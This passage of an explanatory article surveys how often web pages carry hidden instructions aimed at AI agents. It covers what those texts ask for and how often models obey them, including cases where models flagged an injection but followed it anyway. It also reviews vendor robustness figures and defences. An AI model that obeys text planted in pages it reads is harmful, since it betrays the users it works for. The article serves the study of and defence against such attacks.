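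All of these percentages are shares of what Unit 42 detected. Unit 42 didn't disclose the totals, so the percentages can't show how common such pages are. They are consistent with very different totals. The three intent shares almost exactly match 6, 3 and 2 pages out of 21. But if Unit 42 counted injected texts instead of pages, and only the military-glasses page targeted a moderation system, that page's 24 attempts would put the total near 250.

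Social engineering, data syntax and the use of several languages make up 94.3% of the jailbreak methods, leaving 5.7% for the nine methods that disguise an instruction's characters. The glasses page, with its layers of encoding, is therefore unusual in Unit 42's data. Disguised text is harder to detect, though, so its true share could be higher.

### About eight pages in a million

In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues published a count for which the total number of pages searched is known. They processed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection. They searched each page and its HTTP headers for phrases on their list of suspicious ones. HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers don't display.

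Two reviewers then sorted the matches, labelling near-identical ones as a group. They opened representative pages in a browser and kept a match only if the text served as an instruction to an automated system. They accepted every match in headers, however, because such phrases are very unlikely to appear there for any other reason.

This left 9,676 pages on 285 hosts, or about 8 in every million pages. About 11 hosts per million were affected, or one in 87,000. Affected sites averaged 34 of these pages, since a line added to a site's headers or page template appears across the site. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections. Another 18% came from people who supply content such as job postings to a platform, and less than 2% came from users who left comments or posts. Strangers therefore rarely planted instructions in the comments of respectable sites in this sample, though this might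 be more common on social media, which Common Crawl contains little of.

The true rate is higher than 8 per million, but nobody knows by how much. The search could miss instructions that were encoded, written in another language, put in an image or worded differently. For example, the footer of the betting page that Unit 42 reported presents the site as the official one and may contain none of the phrases searched for. Common Crawl also doesn't reach pages behind a login. A site could also show its instructions only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, and some sites already try to recognise them. Andrews, of the security company Signals Corps, found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot.

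An agent's chance of meeting such a page also differs from the overall rate, because it depends on which sites the agent reads. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates among sites ranked lower than 100,000th. An agent that mostly reads well-known sites would meet injections less often than the average rate. An agent that searches for an obscure software error could meet them more often, especially if a scammer has filled a page with the right keywords, as in the first campaign Zscaler reported.

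### What the texts ask for and how long they last

Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They searched directly for the phrases, so these results can't be used to calculate how common injections are. This brought the total to 15,387 injections, all of which the researchers sorted by objective.

| Objective | Injections | Hosts |
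|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because one text can have several objectives.

Nearly all the disruptive texts are instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Only 157 contain destructive commands or something similar, about 1% of the collection whether counted by injection or by host. Data destruction made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections. The two categories don't match exactly, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Unit 42's sample has a far higher share of dangerous-looking pages than the web at large.

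Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as an offensive objective, which overstates the hostility. One of their examples is Bailey's cabbage request, which he wrote to try to protect his writing. Another is a request for random numbers, followed by a claim that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The texts that expose bots often have a practical purpose. One job advert includes an instruction for AI systems to begin their application by admitting they are bots, with a note asking human applicants to ignore it.

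The wording is repetitive. The researchers grouped the texts into 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of the injections. The most common, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. The researchers take this repetition as a sign that the practice is becoming routine. But four of the ten most common templates appear on only one host each, where a single operator has probably repeated the same line across hundreds of pages.

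To see how old the injections were, Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures exaggerate how long a typical injection lasts, because the sample excluded any injection deleted before October 2025. Checking later versions of pages suggests faster turnover. When the researchers reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in ordinary HTML elements (1,583 of 4,608) were gone, in some cases because a job listing had closed.

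### Why the studies disagree about hidden text

Khodayari and colleagues classified 87% of their injections as invisible to human visitors and could confirm only 236 as visible. In Unit 42's data, visible text accounts for more than a third.

Headers explain part of the difference. Just over half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in headers, and Andrews points out that none of Unit 42's ten delivery methods uses headers. But even if those injections are excluded, the 236 visible texts make up only about 3% of the remaining ones.

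The definition of "visible" probably matters too. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Some text below that limit is pale but readable. They also counted 1,802 texts as hidden because they lay outside the visible part of the browser window. If this includes text that a visitor could reach by scrolling, it includes most page footers. That would explain why they found hardly any visible injections in footers, which is where Unit 42 found its published examples.

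The samples also differ in ways that only Unit 42 could describe. The disagreement matters to people building agents, because software that deletes invisible text before a model reads the page would remove most of the injections in one study but leave more than a third of them in the other.

### Pranks, experiments and a rise of unknown size

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a search of the same archive. Google's researchers looked for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether the matching text was suspicious or belonged on the page, and checked the results by hand. They concluded that most authors were individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Other injections were meant to guide AI summaries, promote a business or keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that streams text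 forever. A small number were meant to steal data, but Google saw little use of the more advanced methods published in 2025.

Google reports that malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the numbers are small, ordinary differences between monthly crawls could account for much of the increase. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, partly because more capable AI systems make better targets.

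The most recent scan, by Andrews, covered only the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers direct agents to another resource, such as a file of guidance. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. Signals Corps found two injection attempts in a companion scan of such guidance files on 113,457 sites. The figure of 30 can't be compared with the 8 pages per million, because it counts sites instead of pages and excludes the content of the pages themselves. The results still fit the same pattern, in which text written to annoy or deter AI systems is much more common than text written to rob their users.

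### Whether models follow the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey these injections. They took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML source, the server's raw response including its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked all 5,200 answers by hand and found that the models had followed the injected instruction in 81 of them (1.6%).

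| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium (5) | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large (3) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed (2) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

The 0.6% for closed models, whose developers don't disclose their size, comes from five runs on the group's only two models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. In six runs, a model warned about the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

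Models complied more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9%) than as HTML or a snapshot (1.1% each) or a raw response (0.2%). Small models given plain text reached 8%. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues in the markup. In the recipe page's source code, the sentence about sheep is in an element with white text on a white background, which suggests that the author didn't mean it for readers. Once software strips the markup, the same sentence follows the baking instructions, and the model has less reason to distrust it.

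Many pages were too long for some models in their original form, so about 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw runs ended in errors. Excluding those runs raises compliance on HTML only to about 1.4%, so plain text still looks considerably worse. Some of the 100 injections probably never reached the models in the plain-text runs, because extracting the text normally removes comments, and headers appear only in the raw response. Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many were lost, but the models probably obeyed more than 3.9% of the injections that did reach them.

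These results don't measure how often a complete AI agent would misbehave. The models read one page, wrote one summary and had no tools, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model that changes its summary would also make a payment. A commercial agent may have safeguards that these models lacked, but it may also read dozens of pages during a long task, which gives it more chances to go wrong. The injections were mostly pranks and notices whose writers had probably never tested them, and a scammer who kept rewriting a text until it worked would succeed more often.

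### Newer models and stronger attacks

AI companies test their models against attacks designed to succeed. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that indirect attacks on its GPT-5.6 models succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks on Sol, the version with the highest rate, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. So a model that almost always resists a hostile user can still be vulnerable to text from a web page or an email.

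Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, although a model that fails 2% of the time would still pass all 129 tests about 7% of the time if the tests were independent. On a broader benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. More recent models seem to have improved further. In September 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

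An attack's success rate depends on what the agent is doing and how often the attacker can try, so a single percentage can mislead. VentureBeat reported an extreme case from February 2026 involving Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

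Most of the instructions that researchers have found on real pages would probably fail against the best models of late 2026. But a company that processes pages in bulk has a financial reason to choose a small model and feed it plain text, the combination that produced the 8% rate.

### The defences

Unit 42 names four defences. Spotlighting marks text from the web, for example with a special character between the words, so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. To create an instruction hierarchy, developers train the model to put their instructions above the user's, and both above anything it reads on a page. Adversarial training exposes the model to injection attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Design-level defences restrict what the surrounding software lets an agent do with untrusted text, however the model interprets it.

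The falling success rates suggest that training helps, but they don't show how much each method contributes. Spotlighting and both kinds of training still depend on the model making the right decision every time, while an attacker can try again with almost no effort. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Khodayari and colleagues say it is unclear how well the published defences work on real pages, whose source code is often very long.

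Users can also override the training by accident. In October 2026 Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with instructions hidden in headers. By default, the models noticed the instructions and didn't act on them. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. Developers make much the same request when they ask an agent to install a library according to its documentation.

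Restrictions in the surrounding software don't depend on the model's judgement. If an agent needs its user's approval for every payment, a comment in a page's code can't make it send $5,000 unless the user approves. But this protection works best when the harm requires an action that someone can block. A platform can't stop its ad reviewer from giving verdicts, so it has to check them against evidence from outside the landing page.
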